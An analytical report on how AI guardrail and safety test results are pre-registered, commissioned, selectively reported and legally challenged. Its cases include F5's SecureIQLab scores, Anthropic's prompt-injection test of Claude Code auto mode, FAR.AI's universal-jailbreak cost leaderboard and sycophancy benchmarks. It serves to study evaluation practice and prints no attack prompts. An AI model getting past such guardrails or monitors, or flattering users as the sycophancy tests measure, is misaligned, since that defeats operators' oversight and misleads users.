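| Part of the study | Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added before unblinding |
| Main analysis | Regression with a random effect for each question | Regression with errors adjusted for repeated questions |
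| Length limit for answers through scaffolds | 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 1,024, because of a configuration error |
| Alternative analyses | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main and 384 exploratory |
| Length of prompts in the main analysis | Not specified | Short prompts only |

The length limit could have lowered the scaffolds' scores, because a multiple-choice answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. The change in the number of alternative analyses does not seem to undermine the main result, since map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18 main analyses and in 233 of the 256 exploratory analyses that included it.

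One of the four points on which the study returned to its plan had a large effect. The plan called for an AI judge to identify refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a cruder classifier that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly. Gringras compared them on five exploratory findings and concluded that the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four. For example, scaffolds' intermediate steps appeared to leak information in 39.3% of cases under the classifier, but in 4.4% under the judge. DeepSeek's model appeared to shift by 14.2 points on borderline questions under the classifier, but by 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. None of the five findings was a registered hypothesis, so the main conclusions did not depend on them.

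A second registered plan called for an experiment on fresh questions, but all 600 questions Gringras used had already appeared in the main study, and the paper does not report the registered statistical tests. Gringras therefore presents those 14,400 results as descriptive only. Although the experiment departed from the plan, registration kept the results from being presented as a confirmed prediction.

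### The effect of question format

Gringras's most important finding for published safety scores was not pre-registered. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options rarely reached the copies of the model working on the parts. Gringras suspected that this caused some of the apparent loss of safety. Adding the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

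Gringras then fixed the design of another experiment in advance but did not register it. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the average scores, with MMLU included as a comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
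| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version, with 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus led 75% to 60% in the open-ended version. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the differences between versions combine the effects of format and scoring. As with the crossed prompts and scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested, either choice is defensible and the choice can decide the winner, so a company that ran both versions could publish only the one its model won.

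### Plans designed for AI

Pre-registration came to AI from medicine and psychology, where data are expensive and usually collected only once. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to machine learning, where researchers try many models on the same data. Its plan has two parts. Before training any model, researchers record what they want to predict, how they will divide and filter the data, which measure they will report and which competing models they will compare against. They file the second part after choosing a model but before running it on the test data.

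The first part is needed because researchers can run a test honestly but choose a question that makes the model look good. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a social-media post will be shared at least ten times can be right nearly 100% of the time, because few posts are shared that often. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second. The researchers also asked machine-learning practitioners to use the template in an exercise, and several might have overstated their models' performance without it.

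Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses psychological and economic experiments on AI models. These experiments encourage selective reporting because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, as in ordinary benchmarking, and because the researcher has as many choices as in an experiment on people. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in seven groups. The last column shows close equivalents in guardrail tests.

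| Group | Example from Vaccaro's list | Equivalent in a guardrail test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Switching versions after seeing the first results | Testing three releases and reporting the best |
| Surrounding software | Choosing which tools the agent gets | Choosing the model behind the guardrail |
| Prompts | Rewording them until the expected result appears | Rewording the policy given to the guardrail |
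| Design | Picking tasks on which the model does as expected | Picking favourable test sets |
| Handling of answers | Deciding afterwards whether to retry or drop refusals | Deciding afterwards how to count time-outs |
| Analysis | Trying many measures and reporting the best | Choosing between F1, recall and AUROC |
| Reporting | Leaving out pilot studies | Leaving out failed tests |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different companies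 and truthfully report consistent anchoring in all three, which would seem to confirm the result.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to do the following.

1. Record the exact model versions, settings and full text of the prompts.
2. Disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study.
3. Name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If an AI judge scores the answers, they also fix its version and instructions.
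4. List every variation they will run as a robustness check, and report all of them.
5. Write down in advance any rule for changing course, such as using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.
6. State what data and code they will share, and confirm that data collection has not begun.

It is hard to verify that researchers registered an AI experiment before running it, because they can run one in an afternoon and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released after the registration date. Because that model had not been released when they registered, they could not have tuned the procedure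 on it.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions whose answers they knew. In one, models judged which of 100 academic peer reviews were AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, so presumably none were. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a false result whenever a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

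| Task | False results on one model | Repeated on the next model | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 | 27% |

The researchers had also registered this experiment. Seven combinations gave a false result on the last model released before registration, and one of them still did on the first model released after it.

Waiting for the next model therefore removed about three quarters of the false results, but for different reasons on the two tasks. Counted from the published scores, 24% of all valid runs on the food diaries crossed the 53% line. A combination that had worked on one model worked on the next hardly more often than that, so most of those false results were luck, and a fresh set of diaries would probably have exposed them too. On the peer reviews, only 12% of valid runs crossed the line, but 26% of the false results repeated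 on the next model. Some of those prompts apparently did push models towards the wanted answer, and testing on a new model only partly protects against that.

The median wait was only about ten days. In simulations with the food diaries, the method detected real differences about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. A guardrail maker could apply the method to an attack success rate by committing to measure it with the next release of the guardrail's underlying model, or with the next edition of a test set that someone else maintains.

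### Records of what evaluations disclose

A plan is useful only if readers can find it and compare it with the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that puts AI test results from many sources into one format. It combines a description of each benchmark, the settings of each run and basic facts about each model. For each result, it shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable, but it does not assign grades.

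In a collection covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they checked lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 17% of them on average. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold.

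The cards have a field for a link to a pre-registered plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks, so someone looking up a score there cannot check it against a plan. The empty fields are weak evidence about how many plans exist, because the tool fills most fields automatically from sources that may not record such links. For guardrails, the cards would also need fields for the threshold and the false-positive rate, since the settings they now cover are mainly for language models that write text.

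Reuel also co-authored PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. María Victoria Carro leads the project, and the manuscript was under review in 2025.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, issued an initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests. No final version appears to have followed. Gringras notes that the guidance does not require testers to report both multiple-choice and open-ended results. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so even a final version would not oblige a guardrail maker to register a test or publish a bad result. Vaccaro wants journals and conferences to ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why. Vaccaro also wants funders to consider making registration a condition of grants, but neither step would apply to a company that publishes its figures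 on a product page.

### Objections and replies

Developers often object that their work is exploratory. Choosing a good prompt or threshold requires trying several, and surprising behaviour tends to appear when nobody has planned to look for it. Vaccaro agrees and asks only that researchers label such work as exploratory and confirm the findings in a separate test. Gringras's results on question format, which came from following up an unexpected result, show the value of allowing exploration. A guardrail maker can file its plan after tuning, as long as it does so before running the final test.

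A plan that describes the test but leaves the version number blank can cover every release, which addresses the related complaint that AI products change too fast for plans to keep up. The maker would then owe readers a result for each release. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because expense used to limit how many versions of an experiment researchers could try, and without that limit another safeguard is needed. Publishing the code is a poor substitute for registration because it lets others repeat the final version without showing them which versions the researchers discarded.

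A harder objection to answer is that a company could file many plans in private and reveal only the one that succeeded. If each plan has a 27% chance of a false success on the next model, as in the food-diary test, and the outcomes are independent, a company with five private plans has a 1 − 0.73⁵ = 79% chance of at least one false success. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period. These rules help only if someone looks for the abandoned plans, and a company could spread its plans over several registries or employees. A registry that published every plan on the day of filing would prevent most of this.

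A registered test can still be a bad test. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *Rigor in AI* (2025) that AI researchers too often equate rigour with applying methods correctly, and neglect whether a benchmark measures what they claim it does. Gringras's plan was public, for example, but its first set of sycophancy questions was still wrong. Alternative analyses don't necessarily catch such faults either. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring software counted the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a choice of answer, which created most of a 48-point gap between two products. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

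A guardrail maker could register a test made up entirely of blatant attacks, follow the plan exactly and publish a recall of 99%. Registration would show that the maker had not picked this result from many, but someone who knows the subject would still need to judge whether the prompts resemble a customer's traffic. That review is most useful before the test, while the maker can still change the prompts. Registered reports in psychology already put the review at that stage.

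## Commissioned tests, commercial laboratories and public rankings

A guardrail maker can answer doubts about its own figures by having an outside firm run the test. The product may then be called "independently tested" even if the maker paid for the test, chose the product version and settings, saw the test items beforehand, or could withhold a bad result. In medicine, trials paid for by a drug's maker favour the drug more often than other trials do, so a guardrail buyer needs to know the terms of the test as well as the score.

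### F5's two scores

On 23 March 2026, F5 (2026) published two scores from SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Austin, Texas. In one test, F5 AI Guardrails blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. The laboratory also tested the guardrail together with F5's web firewall, which protects websites and their programming interfaces, and gave the combination a total score of 97.09%.

The 97.09% covers much more than AI attacks, including ordinary attacks on websites, automated bots and attempts to overload a site. For AI attacks alone, F5 reports that adding the guardrail raised protection from 19% to 97%. The 19% is the score of the web firewall by itself, and such firewalls are designed to detect malicious code and web traffic, not manipulative prompts. The increase shows that a guardrail stops far more AI attacks than a product built for another purpose, but not how F5's guardrail compares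 with competing ones.

The guardrail blocked 99.33% of prompt injections in the large test but 95% in the combined one, so its miss rate was about seven times as high in the second. F5 advertises the statistical confidence that nearly 20,000 cases provide, and if the cases were independent, the margin of error on the 98.36% would be only about 0.2 points. But that margin applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The same laboratory got a result about four points lower with other attacks, and chance could plausibly explain the drop only if the second test contained very few injections, perhaps 20 or so.

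F5's announcement gives scores of 98.68% to 99.72% for five of the ten attack categories in the large test. All five are above the overall score, so the combined score for the other five must be below it. F5's product page lists one of those other five, unsafe outputs, at 95.7%.

F5 reports no false-positive rate for the guardrail from either test. The 19,679 cases were all attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The combined test included harmless items, and F5 reports 93.4% "false positive avoidance" for the web firewall, which presumably means the firewall wrongly blocked 6.6% of them.

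The funding is also unclear. F5 writes that it "engaged" SecureIQLab and had no part in designing or running the large test. It does not state what it paid, who chose the settings, or whether it could have kept a poor result private. SecureIQLab's *RSA Conference 2026*, a page for visitors to a trade fair, describes the laboratory's tests as "non-commissioned and funded entirely by SecureIQLab". That can be true only of its public comparisons, and F5's scores do not seem to come from those. The main testing for the laboratory's 2026 web firewall comparison was scheduled to start in April, and for its guardrail comparison in May, after F5 had published. A buyer should therefore treat F5's scores as commissioned results.

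### A public comparison under antivirus rules

The laboratory's own guardrail comparison has much clearer terms. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that the laboratory considered, including F5's, Lakera Guard and Google's Model Armor. SecureIQLab pays for the test. It planned 24 scenarios covering attacks and other risks, and eight in which a guardrail should let harmless text through. The harmless items resemble attacks, such as a training document that discusses prompt injection or an order number that looks like a password. F5's announcement does not include results for harmless text.

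Each product runs at its maker's recommended default settings. This is realistic because many customers use the defaults, but it does not match the products for strictness. Defaults may differ in how strict they are, and Lakera Guard's is the strictest setting it offers.

The score also depends on both blocking and logging. A product gets full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, and 25% for one it logs but lets through. A guardrail that blocked every attack but logged none would score 75%, the same as one that blocked and logged three quarters of the attacks and neither blocked nor logged the rest, although the second would leave the customer much less safe.

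SecureIQLab published this plan on 4 March 2026, more than two months before the main testing, so it partly serves as a pre-registration. However, it leaves some important choices open. For example, SecureIQLab promises to weight the scenarios by risk and relevance to businesses but does not fix the weights, which could determine which of two similar products ranks higher.

The plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets rules for antivirus tests. SecureIQLab had to promise to announce the test publicly, analyse all products fairly and equally, and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. It also promised not to charge makers extra for being test subjects. These rules make it harder to favour one maker, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still use unrealistic prompts.

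The laboratory funds the test itself, but makers must buy marketing rights to use their results in advertising. A maker with a poor score has little reason to buy them, so the laboratory earns more when more products do well. Camp (2025), in *AI testing*, a blog post for SecureIQLab, tells makers that the results can help them "substantiate claims". F5 is also a repeat client or partner, since it lists SecureIQLab reports on two of its data-storage set-ups besides the AI tests. None of this shows that the laboratory has altered a score, but it is a reason to prefer tests whose prompts and verdicts outsiders can check.

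Makers see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them. They can ask to withdraw at any time until the dispute period ends, including after they have seen their results. SecureIQLab considers a request only if the product is outside the test's scope or not generally available, or if the laboratory decides that publication would not serve the public interest. The last ground is vague enough to cover many cases. Still, a product withdrawn after testing is listed in the results as "Tested, not published", so readers can at least see that a result exists.

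SecureIQLab planned to publish on 20 July 2026 but said that dates might change. As of early December, no results appear to be public.

### NSS Labs and its partners

Another laboratory in Austin, NSS Labs, is preparing a similar programme. On the day F5 announced its scores, NSS Labs (2026) wrote that guardrails had "not yet been independently validated through standardized testing". Five days earlier, F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) had similarly complained that the industry lacked broadly accepted, rigorous ways to check whether AI security products work.

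NSS Labs (2026) released its test method on 28 April. It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, accuracy of policy enforcement and effect on speed, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Makers do not see all the test cases in advance, so it is harder for them to tune a product to the test.

NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its maker documents, and does not intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, since a filter for prompt injection should not lose marks for ignoring hate speech. But two products' overall scores may then come from different tests, and a maker can avoid being tested in a weak area by not documenting it. Buyers could compare such products only area by area. NSS Labs appears to have published no product results by early December 2026.

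The programme's lead partner is Keysight, which sells network-testing equipment. Amazon's cloud division, F5 and Microsoft also worked with NSS Labs on two white papers, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs issues whitepapers on enterprise AI governance, launches testing initiative* (2026) and the announcements collected with it. One lists questions that buyers should ask about guardrails. All three companies sell guardrails, so they know the subject well, but they also gain if buyers ask about features their products already have.

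Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, quotes the laboratory's technology chief calling security claims without rigorous, repeatable tests "just empty promises". F5 has since put the other white paper on its *Third-party testing* page, beside its laboratory reports. In its summary, F5 describes that paper as a study of threats and governance gaps and mentions no test of an F5 product.

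### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Anthropic has published the results of a commissioned test and disclosed more of its terms. The test covered auto mode, a guardrail for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. A classifier checks the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or likely to leak data. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with instructions hidden in outside content. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and with auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

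A result of zero does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

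p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 720 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%.

However, ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. If a model reacts the same way every time, the nine repeat runs add no information, so the test amounts to 72 attempts and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%. If the runs are only partly correlated, a standard approximation divides the 720 attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

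| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Anthropic gives only the totals, but results for each scenario would help to estimate the correlation between repeated runs. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode on. If nearly all 42 successes came from five scenarios, repeated runs behave alike and the limit for auto mode is closer to 4%. If they came from 30 or more scenarios, the runs are more independent.

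The rule applies to other perfect scores. Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 harmless prompts in the test by Waibl and colleagues, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1%. F5 reports that its products blocked 100% of attacks involving improper output handling, but without the number of attacks, a reader cannot calculate an upper limit on the share of attacks missed.

The zero also reveals little about the guardrail, because even without such checks, attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most two attacks to stop. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying models. OpenAI's guardrail had more attacks to stop. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, a cut of 69%, although more still got through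 than with auto mode.

Two other tests in Anthropic's article gave auto mode more to catch. In one, Anthropic showed a dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers rejected 14% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. In the other, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. Auto mode missed 12% at first. Anthropic improved it using some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, including on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell to 7% overall.

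On the unseen attacks, the improved version caught about half of those it had missed before, and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its original miss rate there was also 12%, the new one was

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

The same guardrail thus has a miss rate of about 8% in one test and 11% in another, while the attack success rate in a third is zero. Anthropic published all these figures together, which is good practice, but a customer who hears only the zero will get the wrong impression. The article also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks harmless actions.

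Anthropic gives the software versions and several caveats about the comparison. OpenAI had updated its product since the test, and the test left out safeguards that both companies build into their browser tools. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which could have made them more or less effective against newer ones. Trajectory Labs does not appear to have published its own report. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), an outside researcher reported some successful attacks on a Claude model in auto mode, using small samples.

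### FAR.AI's ranking of models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, also found no successful attacks against some models but reported a limit instead of zero. Its ranking, launched in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

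*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report, puts the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It warns that a skilled attacker could do better than these figures suggest, and that passing does not certify a model as secure.

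The ranking cannot help a company choose between guardrail products. It measures everything that protects a model, including the model's own refusals, and it gives a cost in dollars, which cannot be converted into recall. The announcement also does not report how often the models refuse harmless requests.

For buyers, the ranking is more useful as an example of how to run a public test. FAR.AI applied the same attacks to every model and named the ones that did badly. It also withheld some attacks so developers cannot train against the whole test. Its money comes from donors, including more than $30 million from the round announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. However, FAR.AI has helped model developers improve their safeguards through testing, so it would be useful to know whether it has worked with any of the four companies it ranked.

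### Testers with something to sell

A laboratory that a guardrail maker hires may gain from a high score. Firms that sell attack testing have the opposite interest, because a failure shows customers why they need the service. *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, by the security company Mindgard, criticises guardrail makers for advertising 95% to 98% accuracy on tests they helped to choose, and compares this to "marking your own homework". It advises buyers to hire independent specialists to attack the product, a service Mindgard sells.

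Mindgard writes that several customers found their guardrails much weaker in use than advertised, and that it has not yet seen one that an adaptive attacker could not bypass. It names no products and gives no numbers. Its customers are also a biased sample, because companies with a failing guardrail are more likely to hire a testing firm. Still, its general point fits the results of adaptive testing in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its advice to ask makers whether their training data overlaps with the test is sound, and buyers can follow it at no cost.

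News coverage can hide a ranking publisher's commercial interest. In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a ranking of about 100 AI agents, which its *AIRQ* (2026) describes as the first independent one of its kind. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) credited the ranking to "independent researchers". Adversa may well be independent of the companies whose agents it ranked, but it stands to gain if those companies' customers worry about security. Its method is open source, so others can at least check how it reached the scores.

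F5 is in a similar position. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank AI models by how easily attackers can manipulate them, as measured by an attack-testing product that F5 sells. A poor score for a popular model also gives customers a reason to buy F5's guardrail.

### What antivirus and firewall tests do differently

Laboratories have tested firewalls and antivirus programs for decades, and they count false alarms in the results. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) checked 20 antivirus products for false alarms and adjusted the awards of those that raised too many. In CyberRatings' *Cloud Network Firewall*, the testers adjusted any firewall that blocked legitimate traffic until it stopped doing so, and then measured how many attacks it caught. This comes close to comparing all the firewalls at the same false-positive rate, zero.

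Public comparisons in these fields also include low scores. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls and reported results from 36.3% to 98.5%. NSS Labs tested seven business firewalls in 2025, with scores from 46% to 99.6%. In contrast, three scores from announcements about a single product would all be near the top of either comparison. F5's two scores are 98.36% and 97.09%, and NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports 98.85% for a network security service.

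We would expect this pattern if makers published good results and kept poor ones private. But three scores are too few to prove that they did, the products and methods differ, and makers of strong products may be more eager to have them tested. Still, a buyer who sees a single score of 98% cannot tell whether most rivals would have matched it.

A public test can also lead to repairs. In its 2025 firewall comparison, NSS Labs found that attackers could get around products from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, and rated both "Caution". The companies fixed the software, asked for a new test and received a "Recommended" rating within three weeks. Both sets of results are public, so a customer still running the old version can see that the better rating does not apply to it. The second test is good evidence that the companies fixed the weaknesses NSS Labs had found, but weaker evidence about other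 weaknesses.

In 2017 CrowdStrike, which sells antivirus software, sued an earlier incarnation of NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a test of its product, but a federal judge refused to block publication. A year later NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other antivirus makers and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing.

Makers can also decline to take part in public tests. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the 2025 round of public evaluations run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. All three also sell guardrails. A company may have better uses for its engineers' time, but a buyer cannot tell whether an absent product would have done well. Under SecureIQLab's plan for testing guardrails, the laboratory can buy a product whose maker does not volunteer, but this works only if the maker's contract permits testing.

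## Legal cases over accuracy claims, and contracts that forbid testing

A company that advertises an accuracy figure in the United States must already have adequate evidence for it. Regulators have enforced that duty against the sellers of an AI-text detector, an AI weapons scanner and medical AI software, who published the same kinds of figures as guardrail makers do. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought such a case over a guardrail. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, finalised orders in August over false claims for AI products, but those orders concerned a marketing service. Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing tests that could prove a figure wrong.

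### Evidence before the claim

The FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it, under a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision. A company without one breaks the law even if later tests show the claim was true, although the agency may then decide not to sue. If an advertisement mentions evidence, for example with the words "tests prove", the company must have at least that evidence.

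In other cases, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Cost is a weak excuse for a guardrail maker, since another test may take only an afternoon. Expert opinion is a less certain guide because the industry has no agreed test. Approval from an industry's own regulatory body does not automatically protect a company.

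Under its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising*, the FTC applies the same test to claims that a product beats a rival as it does to other advertising. It objects to industry codes that demand stronger evidence for comparisons.

The rule requires companies to have evidence but not to publish it. The FTC asks for it privately, usually one company at a time, so buyers seldom learn whether a company could support its figure.

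### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a detector that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing "with 98.3% accuracy". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text and advertised it to people who mostly wrote marketing copy.

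The students had also tested the model on other kinds of text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. The FTC objected that Workado had applied the 98.3% from one test to a different use, not that anyone had invented the figure. The less favourable results were already public, because the students had posted them online.

The FTC itself was less careful with the numbers. Its complaint compares the detector to a coin toss, which is fair for a user who only wants to know whether AI-written text will be caught. But if the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% recall come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector cleared 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human texts, whereas a coin would clear half. In a press release, the FTC also called 53% the detector's accuracy, although it is the recall, the share of AI-written texts the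 detector caught.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires no payment. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and may not make claims about its detectors without reliable evidence, judged "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". It must keep its test plans and any amendments, the test data, the steps it took to keep training and test data apart, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must also keep every test in its possession that contradicts or qualifies that claim. Similar records from a guardrail maker would show how many poor results it had when it published the good one, which outsiders cannot determine.

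But the public doesn't get to see them. The draft described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although its definitions still refer to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already gave enough protection.

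### Evolv's scanner and its "independent" report

Evolv sells AI scanners that check people for weapons as they walk through, and schools make up about half of its business. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

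Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner, summarised the allegations about the scanner's operating point, or sensitivity setting, in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. At average settings, the scanner allegedly did not reliably detect guns and knives, and at settings that caught more of them, false alarms cancelled much of its advantage over a metal detector. A maker that advertises high detection and few false alarms needs evidence that its product achieves both at the same setting.

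Evolv had also advertised a report by a sports-security centre, NCS4, as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the test, had worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings, and had sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the public version of NCS4's report gave Evolv's scanner 2.84 out of 3 and left out a score of 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. The lower score appeared in a private version, which the research firm IPVM obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%, but even 24% contradicts a promise to detect all weapons. An Evolv employee had deleted the 1.3 score from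 a draft using tracked changes. NCS4 said that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly.

A court entered the order in December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bans unsupported claims about accuracy, false alarms and "testing, or the results of any testing". It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. Evolv paid nothing. Ferguson explains that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC has been unable to recover money under the part of the law it used here. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv disputed the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing and noted that the agency had not challenged the technology's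 "fundamental effectiveness".

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by the AI. The Texas Attorney General concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

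By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000. The rate is also hard to interpret unless readers know whether it counts errors per summary, per sentence or per word, and what makes an error severe.

The September 2024 settlement deals with that second problem. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and possible misuses. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by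 its error rate and paid no money.

### A figure that is true on the chosen test

These cases are relevant to selective reporting only when the advertised claim is broader than the evidence for it. The table applies their reasoning to hypothetical claims about a guardrail.

| Advertised claim | What the maker knows | Would the reasoning apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocks 98% of attacks" | 98% on blatant attacks, 60% on customers' prompts | Very probably, as with Workado |
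| "Independently tested: 98%" | It helped design the test and had poor results removed | Very probably, as with Evolv |
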